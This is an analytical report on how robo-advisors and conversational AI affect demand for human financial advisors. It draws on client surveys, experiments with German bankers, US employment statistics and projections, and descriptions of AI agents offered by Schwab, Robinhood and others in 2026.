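Clients of human advisors and clients of robo-advisors differ by only 9 percentage points in how many have peace of mind now (80% against 71%). They differ by 35 points in how many think they would have it without their advisor (24% against 59%). Most of the reason human advisors seem to add nearly five times as much peace of mind, 56 points against 12, is therefore how clients imagine they would feel alone. A human advisor could not have added 56 points for the robo-advisors' clients, because 59% of them thought they would have peace of mind anyway. Nervous people probably hire human advisors, and confident people use software.

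The groups also overlap. Of the 343 people who used a robo-advisor, 208 had a human advisor as well, so the 71% is weak evidence about clients who used only software.

Clients probably overestimated how much advice added to their returns. Those with human advisors believed it had added five percentage points a year, and those with robo-advisors believed it had added three. Account records do not support gains like these from human advisors. Such overestimates would be expected if investment advice is a credence good, meaning a service whose quality clients can't easily judge even after using it.

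Later Vanguard research suggests a smaller gap in peace of mind. In a survey Vanguard published in 2025, 86% of advised clients reported greater peace of mind, and the share was only "a bit higher" among those with a human advisor (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). That comparison would mean little if very few of the advised clients used software alone. Vanguard also found that 14% of advised clients were highly stressed about money, compared with 27% of people who invested on their own, but people with fewer money worries may be more likely to hire an advisor.

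*Do human advisers make clients happier than robos?* (InvestmentNews, 2016) reports on an early survey by the Financial Planning Association, which represents human planners, and the website Investopedia. Among clients with human planners, 75% were satisfied with them, compared with 73% among clients with robo-advisors. Only about 140 of the 2,002 respondents used a robo-advisor, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

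### Which tasks clients wanted from people

Costa and Henshaw listed 42 tasks based on interviews with 25 investors and 15 advisors, then asked all 1,518 respondents whether they preferred a person or software for each one. The table shows results for some of the tasks, leaving out respondents with no preference.

| Task | Prefer a person | Prefer software |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a relationship with me | 76% | 16% |
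| Work in my best interests | 64% | 20% |
| Make sure I understand my plan | 63% | 22% |
| Work through what-if scenarios | 39% | 36% |
| Achieve positive returns | 35% | 35% |
| Diversify investments | 35% | 38% |
| Manage taxes | 31% | 40% |
| Keep everything simple and organised | 28% | 42% |

Clients most wanted a person to explain things and reassure them, and had no strong view about who managed the portfolio. In a separate ranking of the 42 tasks by how much respondents wanted a person to do them, support through market downturns came ninth and proactive contact tenth. Greig and colleagues found that Vanguard's good advisors contacted clients proactively more often, calling them when nothing was wrong.

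Respondents wanted a person to make sure they understood the plan, but they ranked running scenarios and encouraging them to budget for retirement among the tasks that least needed a person. Under the task models, people would do all of the planning, whereas these clients seem to have distinguished calculating a plan from discussing it.

No task had a majority who preferred software, but 91% of respondents already had a human advisor. Millennials and baby boomers ranked the tasks in almost the same order, but that doesn't establish Costa and Henshaw's conclusion that age makes no difference to what people want. Two people can agree that reassurance needs a human more than tax does, even if only one of them thinks reassurance is worth paying a human for. In the same survey, millennials made up 46% of robo-advisors' clients and 17% of human advisors' clients.

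### Two experiments with German bankers

*In Design and Humans we Trust*, by Breuer, Breuer and Renerken, tested whether people follow software's advice more when a human delivers it. One of the three researchers works at a university run by Germany's savings banks. They recruited 219 people, with an average age of 26, through another university's database. Participants divided an imaginary €50,000 between cash and several funds or shares, saw a recommendation, and could then change their allocation. They did this four times and earned about €16 on average, depending on their results.

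For 135 of them, the recommendation simply appeared on the screen. The other 84 had a video call with a bank employee, who put their answers into the same software and read out its recommendation as the employee's own. Breuer and colleagues measured how much of the advice each participant ignored:

advice ignored = distance from final choice to recommendation / distance from first choice to recommendation

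Suppose the software recommends 60% in a share fund and 40% in cash. A participant who first chose 20% in the fund and then moved to 40% has gone halfway to the recommendation and scores 0.5. Participants who adopt the recommendation completely score 0, and those who don't move score 1.

Participants trusted the advice more when a banker gave it, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it less. They scored about 0.16 higher on a measure of how far they stayed from the advice, so someone who would have moved halfway toward it with software alone would move only about a third of the way with a banker. Participants with a banker also put less of their money at risk, 53% compared with 59%, although *Money Doctors* predicts that people take more risk with someone they trust. Breuer and colleagues suggest that people hold back because a human might betray them.

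The finding on trust is better supported than the one on behaviour. The difference in advice-taking became clear only after Breuer and colleagues adjusted for personality and cultural attitudes. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, and those who met a banker answered the personality questions a few days beforehand rather than at the end. The bankers were strangers who had a script and were told not to explain anything beyond what was on the screen. A real advisor's explanations may be why clients follow her advice.

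Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found the opposite among customers of a large German savings bank. They trained a neural network to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. Then 27 of the bank's employees saw the network's risk ratings and made their own recommendations. The bankers often disagreed with the network but were no more accurate. On the ten loans the researchers went on to use, the network and the bankers were each right about seven.

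In autumn 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches and offered them €100 to invest in each of the ten loans, with a chance that one of their decisions would count for real money. Customers decided once without advice and once with it. The researchers randomly told them that the advice came from AI, from a banker working with AI, or from a banker, though the bankers had used AI in both cases. The researchers analysed the answers of 130 customers.

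Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from AI alone. On the four loans where the advice was identical, they followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without. They followed advice from "a banker" about as often as advice from a banker with AI, so they apparently didn't think the combination was better than a person alone.

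The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones. The difference between the two estimates is within the margin of error, though it suggests that a human matters more when people feel unsure. Yang and colleagues also report that customers earned about 45% more when a banker was involved. Their calculation uses a logarithmic scale that gives great weight to very low payoffs, so the average gain in euros may have been quite different.

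Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment online in 2024 with 87 German speakers. This time everybody received the same advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time. They followed it in 71% of cases when a banker was involved and 65% when one wasn't, a smaller difference that was clear only after statistical adjustments. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, because a belief that bankers were more accurate did not explain it. They warn that the same trust could lead people to follow bad advice.

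Several differences could explain why bankers made advice more persuasive in one experiment and less in the other. Yang and colleagues' customers were in a branch of a bank they already used, and the banker had the final say over the recommendation. Breuer and colleagues' students met a stranger who only passed the recommendation on. In *Money Doctors*, trust comes partly from familiarity, so people may trust a banker at their own bank more than a stranger on a screen, but neither experiment tested this.

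No customer in Yang and colleagues' experiment spoke to a banker about the loans. The same ten recommendations were used for every customer in a group, and knowing that a banker had been involved was enough to produce the benefit. If that holds for investment advice generally, a firm could gain much of the benefit by having a few people approve its software's recommendations and telling clients that they had. That would support far fewer jobs than Vanguard's two hours of conversation per client each year.

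### Using robo-advice and human advice together

Surveys of the general public can show whether people who use robo-advice give up human advisors. *Financial literacy, robo-advising, and the demand for human financial advice* (Aristei and Gallo, 2025) used a 2023 Bank of Italy survey of about 5,000 adults. Roughly 30% had consulted an online platform for automated advice in the past year. The question was broad, so many of these respondents may only have looked for information without investing.

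Among people who had recently bought a financial product, users of robo-advice were 10.8 percentage points more likely to have relied on an independent human advisor and 5.8 points less likely to have relied on the staff of a bank or another firm selling the product. Robo-advice therefore seems to replace the salesperson rather than the independent advisor. D'Acunto and colleagues also found that clients in India asked for more human advice after adopting the portfolio optimiser.

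People may also turn to robo-advice and independent human advisors for the same reason. Italians who had recently lost money to an investment scam were 21 percentage points more likely to use robo-advice and 17 points more likely to consult an independent advisor. A bad experience with a salesperson might explain both choices, even if neither kind of advice creates demand for the other.

### What investors said about AI in 2026

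In June 2026, Vanguard surveyed 6,686 of its own investors and found that about a third had used AI for help with personal finance, investing or retirement (Almazora, 2026, *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard*). The share was 43% among millennials and younger investors but 15% among baby boomers and older investors. Most of those who used AI did so to learn about a topic or test an idea. They were about three times as likely to use it to prepare for or review a meeting with a professional as to replace one.

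Of those who had used AI, 32% said it had made them value human advice more, and 2.9% said it had made them value it less. Saying that AI lifts demand for human advice would overstate this result, because about 65% reported neither effect and someone can value human advice more without hiring an advisor. Among clients who already had an advisor, 41% said AI made them value their advisor more, and 2% said less.

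In every generation, 54% to 63% of respondents had high trust in guidance from a human advisor, and no more than 6% had high trust in conversational AI. Of those who had used AI, 37% believed it had given them wrong or misleading information, and 44% couldn't tell whether it had.

AI did better on conflicts of interest, with about four in ten users saying chatbots were better than human advisors at avoiding them and giving unbiased guidance. This resembles the Italian finding that people use automated advice in place of staff with something to sell. The users' view may be too optimistic when a brokerage owns the chatbot.

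Other surveys broadly agree that people consult AI but want a human involved:

- More than 2,100 US investors answered a survey for SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, and the consultancy KPMG. Randall (2026), in *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices*, reports that trust in AI alone had fallen and that demand for human guidance had grown in every generation.
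- HSBC found that 57% of affluent US investors used AI for financial tasks, but only 7% called it the biggest influence on their latest investment decision. According to InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (2026), 59% named financial professionals or institutions.
- Affluent investors want advice that uses AI but still value human advisors for personal guidance, according to Traders Magazine's *Human Advice Remains Central as Investors Embrace AI* (2026), a press release on research by the consultancy Cerulli.

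These results are hard to combine because each survey measured something different. HSBC's 59% also includes institutions, so an investor who followed a bank's published research could be counted without speaking to anyone. The SIFMA–KPMG survey is the most useful on trends because the others mostly cover a single point in time.

People seem more willing to ask AI about money than to act on its answers. In *AI financial advice sparks demand for human advisors among Gen Z*, Randall (2026) describes research by the insurer New York Life, which found that most Americans who consult AI about money don't follow its guidance. In a survey for TD Bank, 62% of Americans trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations autonomously. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* adds that 48% would be more confident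 with human review. TD's published figures don't show how many would pay for that review.

### Who paid for the surveys, and who answered them

Most of the organisations behind these surveys earn money from human advice or from firms that sell it.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, 2021 | Automated and human advice | People who already used advice |
| Vanguard, 2026 | Automated and human advice | Its own investors |
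| SIFMA and KPMG | SIFMA represents securities firms, and KPMG advises companies | US investors |
| HSBC | Banking and wealth management | Affluent US investors |
| Cerulli | Research for investment and advisory firms | Affluent investors |
| New York Life | Insurance, largely through agents | Americans |
| TD Bank | Banking | Americans |
| Bank of Italy | Nothing to investors, as a central bank | Italian adults |

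A survey's sponsor can influence the result by choosing the question. In September 2026, Schwab surveyed more than 500 clients and prospective clients around the launch of its AI assistant. It reported that 65% thought AI could either help with routine tasks or play a meaningful role in investing when paired with human expertise. That figure could include people who wanted AI only for routine tasks. The card issuer Credit One Bank (2026), which has no advisors to promote, led instead with the 51% of US consumers who expect AI to replace financial advisors. Both results could be accurate, since people can expect a change they don't want.

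Existing clients are a selected group because unhappy ones tend to leave. Suppose 100 people hire an advisor, 60 like the service and 40 don't, and half of the unhappy ones quit. A survey of the remaining 80 would find that 75% were satisfied. Fidelity's Canadian business found that 88% of people with a financial advisor trusted that advisor most for financial information, while 5% trusted AI most, according to Wealth Professional's *Most Canadians still prefer human advisors over AI for financial advice*. People who trusted a free chatbot more would be unlikely to pay an advisor.

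However, the preference for human advisors extends well beyond their own clients, so selection doesn't fully explain it. Gallup surveyed Americans in general for Edward Jones, a brokerage with thousands of human advisors. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* reports that 79% had confidence in financial advisors and less than 30% trusted AI for financial guidance. This preference may reflect how new the technology is as much as what people will want in ten years.

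### What people say and what they pay for

In Vanguard's 2026 survey, 80% to 85% of respondents in each age group were uncomfortable with AI taking action on their behalf. Yet robo-advisors, including Vanguard's own, already act for clients, for example by rebalancing their portfolios. Many respondents may not think of rebalancing as AI, or may accept it because it follows fixed rules. Some investors are willing to give AI more control. Robinhood says that more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts in which AI agents can trade, although by default the customer has to approve each trade.

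More clients also say they are interested in human advisors than hire one. Of the 135 people in Costa and Henshaw's survey who used only a robo-advisor, 88% were willing to work with a human advisor. Among those with only a human advisor, 93% would look for a service that included one if they had to leave. Costa and Henshaw infer that robo-advisors are no threat to human advisors, but the first group said whether they were open to a human, while the second said what they would look for next. Many in the second group might also have been willing to try software.

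Yet few of Wealthfront's clients leave each year, although any of them could hire a human advisor. The Vanguard clients who keep paying for the company's hybrid of software and human advisors show that people sometimes act on their stated preference for human advice.

Costa and Henshaw did not mention a price in either question. A client with $50,000 might accept a human advisor at no extra cost, hesitate at Vanguard's additional $75 a year, and refuse to pay the $360 that Schwab charged.

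## What employment figures show about human advisors

If software had replaced human advisors, firms would by now employ fewer of them or pay them less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "personal financial advisors" as a separate occupation, and their number grew quickly during most of the robo-advisor era but has fallen slightly since 2023.

### A prediction and the record since

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known prediction about automation in a study that first appeared in 2013. They estimated how susceptible about 700 US occupations were to automation and concluded that 47% of existing jobs were at high risk. Personal financial advisors scored 58%, in the middle of three risk bands, according to a 2026 presentation from the Chicago Fed. Frey and Osborne thought machines would struggle most with perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social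 intelligence, the last of which advisors need when a frightened client calls.

The 58% is an estimate of whether technology could do the job, not a forecast that 58% of advisors would lose their jobs. It was a poor guide to hiring. Between 2019 and 2024, employment in the 18 middle-band occupations that the Chicago Fed examined fell by 6.3% on average. But employment of financial advisors rose by 28.7%, the largest gain in the group, and their pay rose by 34.3%, while consumer prices rose by about 23%.

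The longer record points the same way. Michael Handel's 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, gives 149,500 advisors on employers' payrolls in 2009, the year before Betterment opened to clients. By May 2025 there were 266,800, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). That is a rise of 78%, compared with 19% for all occupations. (The Bureau revised its job categories twice in between, so the comparison is approximate.)

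Growth had been faster before robo-advisors, at 87% between 1999 and 2009. Handel attributes part of that earlier growth to more people planning for retirement, and leaves open whether robo-advisors explain much of the slowdown. The timing gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the number of advisors on payrolls grew by about 3.5% a year from 2009 to 2019, when robo-advisors were mostly small, and by about 5% a year from 2019 to 2024, when robo-advisors were much larger.

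Median earnings for full-time advisors also rose, from $1,194 a week in 2008 to $1,897 in 2025, according to *Table Data* from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Prices rose by about half over the same period, so the typical advisor earned around 6% more after inflation.

However, robo-advisors may have been too small to affect national totals. Wealthfront has about 1.5 million clients. If all of them would otherwise have hired a human advisor, and each advisor served 250 clients, Wealthfront would have displaced 6,000 advisors, or 2% of the occupation. The true number must be far lower, because most of those clients had too little money for an advisor to take them on. Handel similarly suggests that, across the industry, cheap automated advice may have reached people who could never have afforded a human advisor.

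### Ageing savers and rising markets

Demand for advice would probably have grown even without any change in technology. *In the money* (Rieley, 2018), an article for the Bureau, cites an ageing population and the decline of traditional pensions, which pay retired workers a set income. These pensions covered 30% of adults born in the 1940s and 1950s but will cover 11% of those born in the 1980s. People without one have to decide how much to save and which investments to buy.

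Rising markets also helped. An advisor who has 100 clients with $500,000 each and charges 1% a year brings in $500,000. If markets double her clients' balances, she brings in $1 million without finding a new client. Her firm can pay her more, or hire a second advisor and give each of them 50 clients. US share prices rose more than sixfold between May 2009 and May 2025, which must have paid for some of the extra advisors. It isn't possible to tell from the employment figures how much of the growth came from rising markets and how much from clients wanting more human help.

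Economists at the Bureau have also argued that older people will sustain demand for human advisors because they trust software less and have more complicated finances. Rieley cites a survey in which investors who used robo-advisors were 48 on average, while those who did not were 62. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) cites another survey, from 2023, in which only 5.9% of robo-advisor users were 60 or older.

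This argument has two weaknesses. First, clients of Vanguard's hybrid service were about 64 on average, so older people will accept automated portfolios when they come with a human advisor. Second, a 48-year-old who used a robo-advisor in 2016 is now 58. The preference for human advisors will shrink with each generation if people like her keep their habits as they age, but not if they turn to human advisors as retirement approaches.

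### Seven projections in less than two decades

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for each occupation. The first and fourth rows below come from Handel, and the second from Rieley. The 7% for 2018–28 comes from the Bureau's *U.S. Department of Labor Report Occupational Outlook Handbook* (2020), and the end figure in that row was calculated by applying that rate to Handel's count for 2018. The fifth row comes from Machovec and colleagues, the sixth from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and the last from the Bureau's *Personal Financial Advisors*, updated in August 2026.

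| Decade | Jobs at the start | Projected growth | Projected jobs at the end | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 208,400 | 30% | 271,200 | More people planning for retirement |
| 2016–26 | 271,900 | 15% | 312,300 | Ageing and fewer pensions outweigh a "dampening effect" from robo-advisors |
| 2018–28 | 271,700 | 7% | About 291,000 | – |
| 2019–29 | 263,000 | 4% | 274,600 | Rising demand outweighs greater use of robo-advisors |
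| 2023–33 | 321,000 | 17% | 375,900 | Robo-advisors compete at core tasks, but older clients prefer people |
| 2024–34 | 326,000 | 10% | 357,200 | – |
| 2025–35 | 299,400 | 1% | 303,500 | AI tools "may moderate" demand, while retirement and inheritance support it |

The first projection was almost exactly right, since the Bureau counted 271,700 advisors in 2018. The projection for 2029 was much too low, and the count passed it by 2023. The projection of 312,300 jobs in 2026 is harder to judge, because the Bureau's count was above that level in 2024, at 326,000, but 12,900 below the projection in 2025.

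The newest of the seven projections is the only one in which advisor employment grows more slowly than the average occupation. The outlook also changed very quickly. Using what the Bureau knew in June 2024, Machovec and colleagues expected 375,900 advisors in 2033. The latest projection is 303,500 in 2035, about a fifth lower. Some 21,600 of that difference comes from the lower starting count, and the other 50,800 from slower growth.

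The Bureau of Labor Statistics says AI may slow employment growth but doesn't say how much of the slower projected growth it explains. The Bureau's accompanying *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where there is convincing evidence. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. Since the projected growth rate went from 4% to 17% to 1% within about six years, the 1% figure deserves little more confidence than the earlier two.

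Past growth is an unreliable guide to an occupation's future, since jobs that survive one technology can still be lost to a later one. The number of bank tellers grew for decades alongside cash machines. But by 2018, according to Rieley, the Bureau was projecting that tellers' jobs would fall by 8.3% over the decade to 2026 because of mobile banking and more capable machines.

### Whether 26,600 advisors disappeared in a year

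The Bureau's count of advisors fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025, but other counts of the same occupation moved quite differently. The drop would be strong evidence of replacement only if firms had actually cut that many advisors.

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs, as used in the projections | 321,000 | 326,000 | 299,400 |
| On employers' payrolls in May | 272,190 | 270,480 | 266,800 |
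| Full-time employees, according to a survey of households | 412,000 | 400,000 | 444,000 |

The 2023 payroll figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The 2024 payroll figure comes from *Personal Financial Advisors*, a careers site's summary of the Bureau's data. The household figures come from FRED's *Employed full time*.

Payrolls shrank by only 3,680 in the last year. The remaining 22,900 or so, about 86% of the fall, must come from advisors outside the payroll survey or from the way the Bureau combines its sources. The self-employed are the most likely explanation. An earlier edition of the Bureau's handbook, reproduced in CollegeGrad's *Personal Financial Advisors*, counted 330,300 advisors and classed 19% of them, about 63,000, as self-employed. In the 2026 edition, four industries account for 87% of advisors, which leaves at most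 about 39,000 for everyone else, including the self-employed.

Some independent advisors may really have retired or sold their practices. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates self-employment from the household survey and uses a conversion table to divide the figures among occupations. The survey probably reaches few self-employed advisors, so a small change in who answers, or in the conversion, could shift the estimate by thousands.

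The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* that successive projections are not always comparable, because it changes its classifications and procedures and revises old data. These reasons are not specific to financial advisors, so we can't tell how much of the fall each one explains.

The payroll count pools three years of responses, so a sudden change in staffing would take time to show up fully. The household survey found 11% *more* full-time advisors in 2025. Its totals are higher than the payroll survey's, perhaps because people describe their own jobs, and a broker whose employer would list him as a sales agent may call himself a financial advisor. The counts suggest that the long rise in advisors' employment has stopped, at least for now, but they don't support a loss of 26,600 jobs.

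### What "very high" exposure to AI means

In August 2026 the Bureau began sorting occupations into four categories of AI exposure. Personal financial advisors are in the top category, "very high", along with web developers and customer service representatives.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how the Bureau combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do in theory, two of them based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau ranked every occupation on each source, took one median rank for theory and another for use, and grouped occupations with similar results.

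The Bureau warns that exposure is not a forecast of job losses and does not distinguish between AI automating work and AI helping people do it. If AI cuts the time an advisor spends writing up a meeting from 30 minutes to ten, her exposure is the same whether she spends the other 20 minutes with a client or her firm uses the time saved to employ fewer advisors. The theoretical sources also assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

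The usage records are also ambiguous because they match conversations to an occupation's tasks without showing whether anyone in that occupation took part. If a nurse asks Copilot how to divide her savings, her question could count towards advisors' exposure to AI even though no advisor used it.

Occupations in the top category have fared differently so far. The number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, while the number of advisors on payrolls fell by 1.4%. No one could have predicted this difference from the category alone.

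### Hiring inside advisory firms

AI might replace advisors' support staff first. The Bureau expects office and administrative support jobs across the economy to fall by 4% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI. That release has no separate figure for support staff at advisory firms, so the evidence about them comes mostly from what the firms' leaders say.

Greenberg (2026), in *AI is reshaping wealth management hiring, but human advice remains safe*, interviewed three of them:

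- Andrew Mescon of Ballast Rock Private Wealth had cut no back-office staff and didn't intend to. He expected to hire fewer people for marketing, and thought AI might eventually reduce demand for paraplanners, who help advisors prepare financial plans.
- Blake Butler of Canterbury Capital Wealth Management thought AI suited routine jobs such as processing transfers and resetting passwords. He used it to save time rather than to reduce staff.
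- Ethan Jung of Abundo Wealth had never hired back-office staff, because he had written software to do the work. He said it let advisors see more clients, though the article gives no number.

The article's summary says that AI is "eliminating back-office roles", yet none of the three firm heads described laying anyone off. They mostly described people they would not hire or had never hired. Employment statistics record jobs that end, but not jobs that a firm like Abundo never created. The sample is also very small, and all three firms are run by people who sell human advice.

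Fewer junior jobs could eventually lead to fewer advisors. New advisors usually train under senior ones for more than a year, according to the Bureau. If software drafts the plans and meeting notes that trainees used to draft, a firm has less reason to hire trainees and may be short of experienced advisors ten years later. Greenberg cites a 2024 study by the Society for Human Resource Management in which 78% of hiring managers expected AI to lead to layoffs of recent graduates, though that figure doesn't measure actual layoffs.

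Firms can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing advisors who retire. The Bureau expects 17,100 openings for advisors a year, or 171,000 over the decade, and only 4,100 of the 171,000 come from growth. The rest arise when advisors retire or change occupation. If firms left one in ten of those vacancies unfilled, the number of advisors would fall by about 12,600, or 4%, between 2025 and 2035 instead of rising by 1%. The Bureau's previous projection was 24,100 openings a year, so it already expects a much tighter market for newcomers.

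### The tasks behind a headcount

The number of advisors could stay the same while software took over an entire part of their work, as task models would predict. An advisor who spent half her week choosing funds in 2005 and now spends that time calling clients counts as one advisor in both years. The Bureau's description of the job still covers recommending investments, monitoring accounts, explaining risks, planning for retirement and giving seminars to find clients.

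The count also groups together very different jobs, such as a planner in Vanguard's shared pool and an advisor who has known a family for twenty years. It excludes some of the human work that automation created. An engineer who tests Wealthfront's rebalancing code would normally be counted as a software worker, and the person who checks the company's disclosures as a compliance officer.

National figures don't record how many clients each advisor serves, so they would not show a doubling of caseloads. Detecting such a change would require records of how advisors spend their hours, kept across many firms for many years. Vanguard's meeting logs provided such records for one firm.

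## How far the robo-advisor record applies to conversational AI

Most clients in Vanguard's meeting logs and Wealthfront's records used software that could not hold a conversation. By late 2026, clients could ask a conversational AI why their savings had shrunk, and some brokerages let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) trade for them. Software can now attempt much of the work that clients used to pay people for. The robo-advisor record is therefore most useful where clients wanted a person for reasons other than the software's limitations.

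### The six functions in late 2026

| Function | Robo-advisors | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the portfolio | Bought index funds and rebalanced them by fixed rules | Can do the same from instructions in plain English, but less predictably |
| Planning | Projected savings from answers to a form | Can ask follow-up questions, compare options and draft a plan |
| Explaining and reassuring | Sent alerts and standard explanations | Can discuss a client's own portfolio at any hour |
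| Handling unusual cases | Left them to people | Can explain the options, though firms still pass hard requests to staff |
| Supervising the algorithm | Left it to people, with some automatic checks | Can help to test code, but AI agents need more supervision themselves |
| Winning clients | Relied on advertising, low fees and referrals | Can hold a persuasive conversation with a stranger |

Portfolio management has gained the least from conversational AI. An AI agent can buy two index funds and rebalance them, but Betterment's software already did that, the same way every time, for 0.25% a year.

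Planning has changed much more. A chatbot can ask the follow-up question that a robo-advisor's form lacked, so the nurse can tell it about the house she hopes to buy. It can then discuss her credit card or the family farm, although nobody programmed it for either topic.

The same flexibility makes supervision harder. An engineer can test a rule that trades when drift reaches 3%, because it has only a few possible outcomes, but nobody can list everything an agent might do if a customer tells it to look for opportunities overnight. Many agents running on the same few models might also buy or sell the same shares at once.

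### Who has authority over the account

Schwab began rolling out Charley, an AI assistant for its US retail clients, in October 2026. According to Almazora, it answers typed or spoken questions about balances, transfers and tax documents. It can also complete some tasks, such as adding a beneficiary or enrolling a security in dividend reinvestment, and pass harder requests to Schwab's staff. None of these tasks involves deciding how to invest, so Charley's work resembles a call centre's more than an advisor's. But it could take over some of the work of reassuring clients, because a client who asks why her balance fell may want to know whether to worry.

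Schwab planned this division of labour from the start. At its investor day it promised "clear handoffs to human agents", according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab touts AI as its biggest growth lever at investor day*. Another Schwab AI feature, Portfolio Insights, summarises how a client's portfolio has moved since the previous day's close and recaps news about the shares that moved it most. It explains these changes without involving a person, though a daily account of losses might alarm a client who would otherwise not have looked.

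Schwab is warier of other companies' AI. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot in which traders connect an outside model to Schwab's systems. Schwab controls the login, and the model can't move client funds. Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026) reports that the firm also blocks agents that try to log in for a client without Schwab's approval. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said a particular agent might try 30 to 50 times a week, which is very few for so large a brokerage. JPMorgan also blocks outside agents, including Muse, which Meta launched for consumers in September. Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits.

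Robinhood gives AI much more authority. In May 2026 it let customers connect their own agents, and in late September it began offering ready-made ones to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). In a demonstration, a customer could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and type instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". An agent can also check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold.

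The agent can use only the money in a separate account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time. Almazora says that the customer must approve each trade by default, while Roberts describes approval as something customers can choose. When the first version launched in May, Robinhood (2026) warned that agents might place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. Whichever setting is the default, customers can apparently let the agent trade without their approval.

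Customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts by late September, up from 70,000 in early July, according to The Information. That is only about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers, and opening an account doesn't show that someone trusts an agent with much money. Roberts adds that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day, or about 200 per account. Most of these are presumably requests for data. If agents traded that often, hardly anyone would check each trade before approving it.

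Other products are for advisors. Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors launched in September with more than a dozen partners (Salinger, 2026, *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?*). Schwab, which holds client accounts for many independent advisors, lets Claude read data but not change anything. Vanguard's Expert Insights is also meant to let advisors handle more work (Blake, 2026, *AI Advisory Tools at Schwab and Vanguard Spare Advisors*). Blake cites a survey in which 82% of advisors used AI tools and 53% were putting the time they saved into strategic work with clients. If that time goes to existing clients, they may get better service, but advisors won't be able to take on the smaller accounts they now turn away.

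| Product | What the AI may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Schwab's Charley | Answer questions and complete routine tasks | The client, with Schwab's staff for harder requests |
| Outside models that Schwab approves | Help clients trade, but not move money | The client, within Schwab's limits |
| Robinhood's agents | Trade in a separate account | The client, or the agent if the client lets it trade alone |
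| Claude for Financial Advisors, at Schwab | Read account data | The advisor |
| Vanguard's Expert Insights | Support the advisor's work | The advisor |
| Muse, at Schwab and JPMorgan | Nothing | The firm, which blocks it |

Robinhood's approach to liability differs from the robo-advisor record. When Betterment's code failed to harvest losses, Betterment had to answer for it because it was the client's investment adviser. Under Robinhood's terms for outside agents, the company does not supervise or audit them, and the customer assumes all the risk. Roberts reports that the company doesn't regard hosting its ready-made agents as giving advice either. It compares an agent's suggestions to what a customer might hear from a friend or find on the internet. Courts and regulators may disagree, but for now a customer who uses an agent may have neither a human advisor nor a company that accepts responsibility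 for the advice.

### Tests of AI's financial advice

In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) gave human advisors and language models the same ten cases describing fictional clients. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 advisors from private banks in Western Europe read the cases and recommended one of seven portfolios for each client, from 1 (the safest) to 7 (the riskiest). The researchers later gave the cases to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. One version of the prompt contained only the client's case, and the other began with the profile of one of the human advisors, including how that advisor invested their own money.

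Both models were more cautious than the professionals. The table shows the results for the prompt without an advisor's profile. The last column shows each gap multiplied by 1.07 percentage points, the paper's estimate of the expected annual return lost with each step down the scale.

| | Average portfolio | Gap from human advisors | Expected return given up each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisors | 3.68 | – | – |
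| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 0.19 | 0.2 points |
| Gemini 2 Flash-Lite | 2.53 | 1.15 | 1.2 points |

Suppose the nurse's $50,000 would earn 5% a year in the portfolio that a human advisor picked. After 20 years she would have about $133,000. With GPT-4o's average shift she would have $128,000, and with Gemini's $105,000. (These losses, of about 4% and 21%, fit the dollar amounts in the paper better than its abstract, which gives a range of 1% to 7%.)

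But these are losses only if the human advisors were right, and nobody knows the right portfolio for a fictional client. The advisors also had biases. Those who held more shares tended to have real clients who held more, and those with riskier portfolios were more likely to recommend the riskiest options to the fictional clients. GPT-4o showed essentially no such pattern, and Gemini showed it only when the prompt described the advisor. Still, Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculate that the safer portfolios gave up return without much reducing long-term risk. In *Money Doctors*, a good advisor gives nervous clients the confidence to invest, while these models tended toward caution.

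Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o's caution is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Sol or Opus 4.8, which Robinhood's customers can now use, would behave. A firm could also avoid the problem by having a language model talk to the client and an ordinary optimiser, like Wealthfront's, choose the portfolio.

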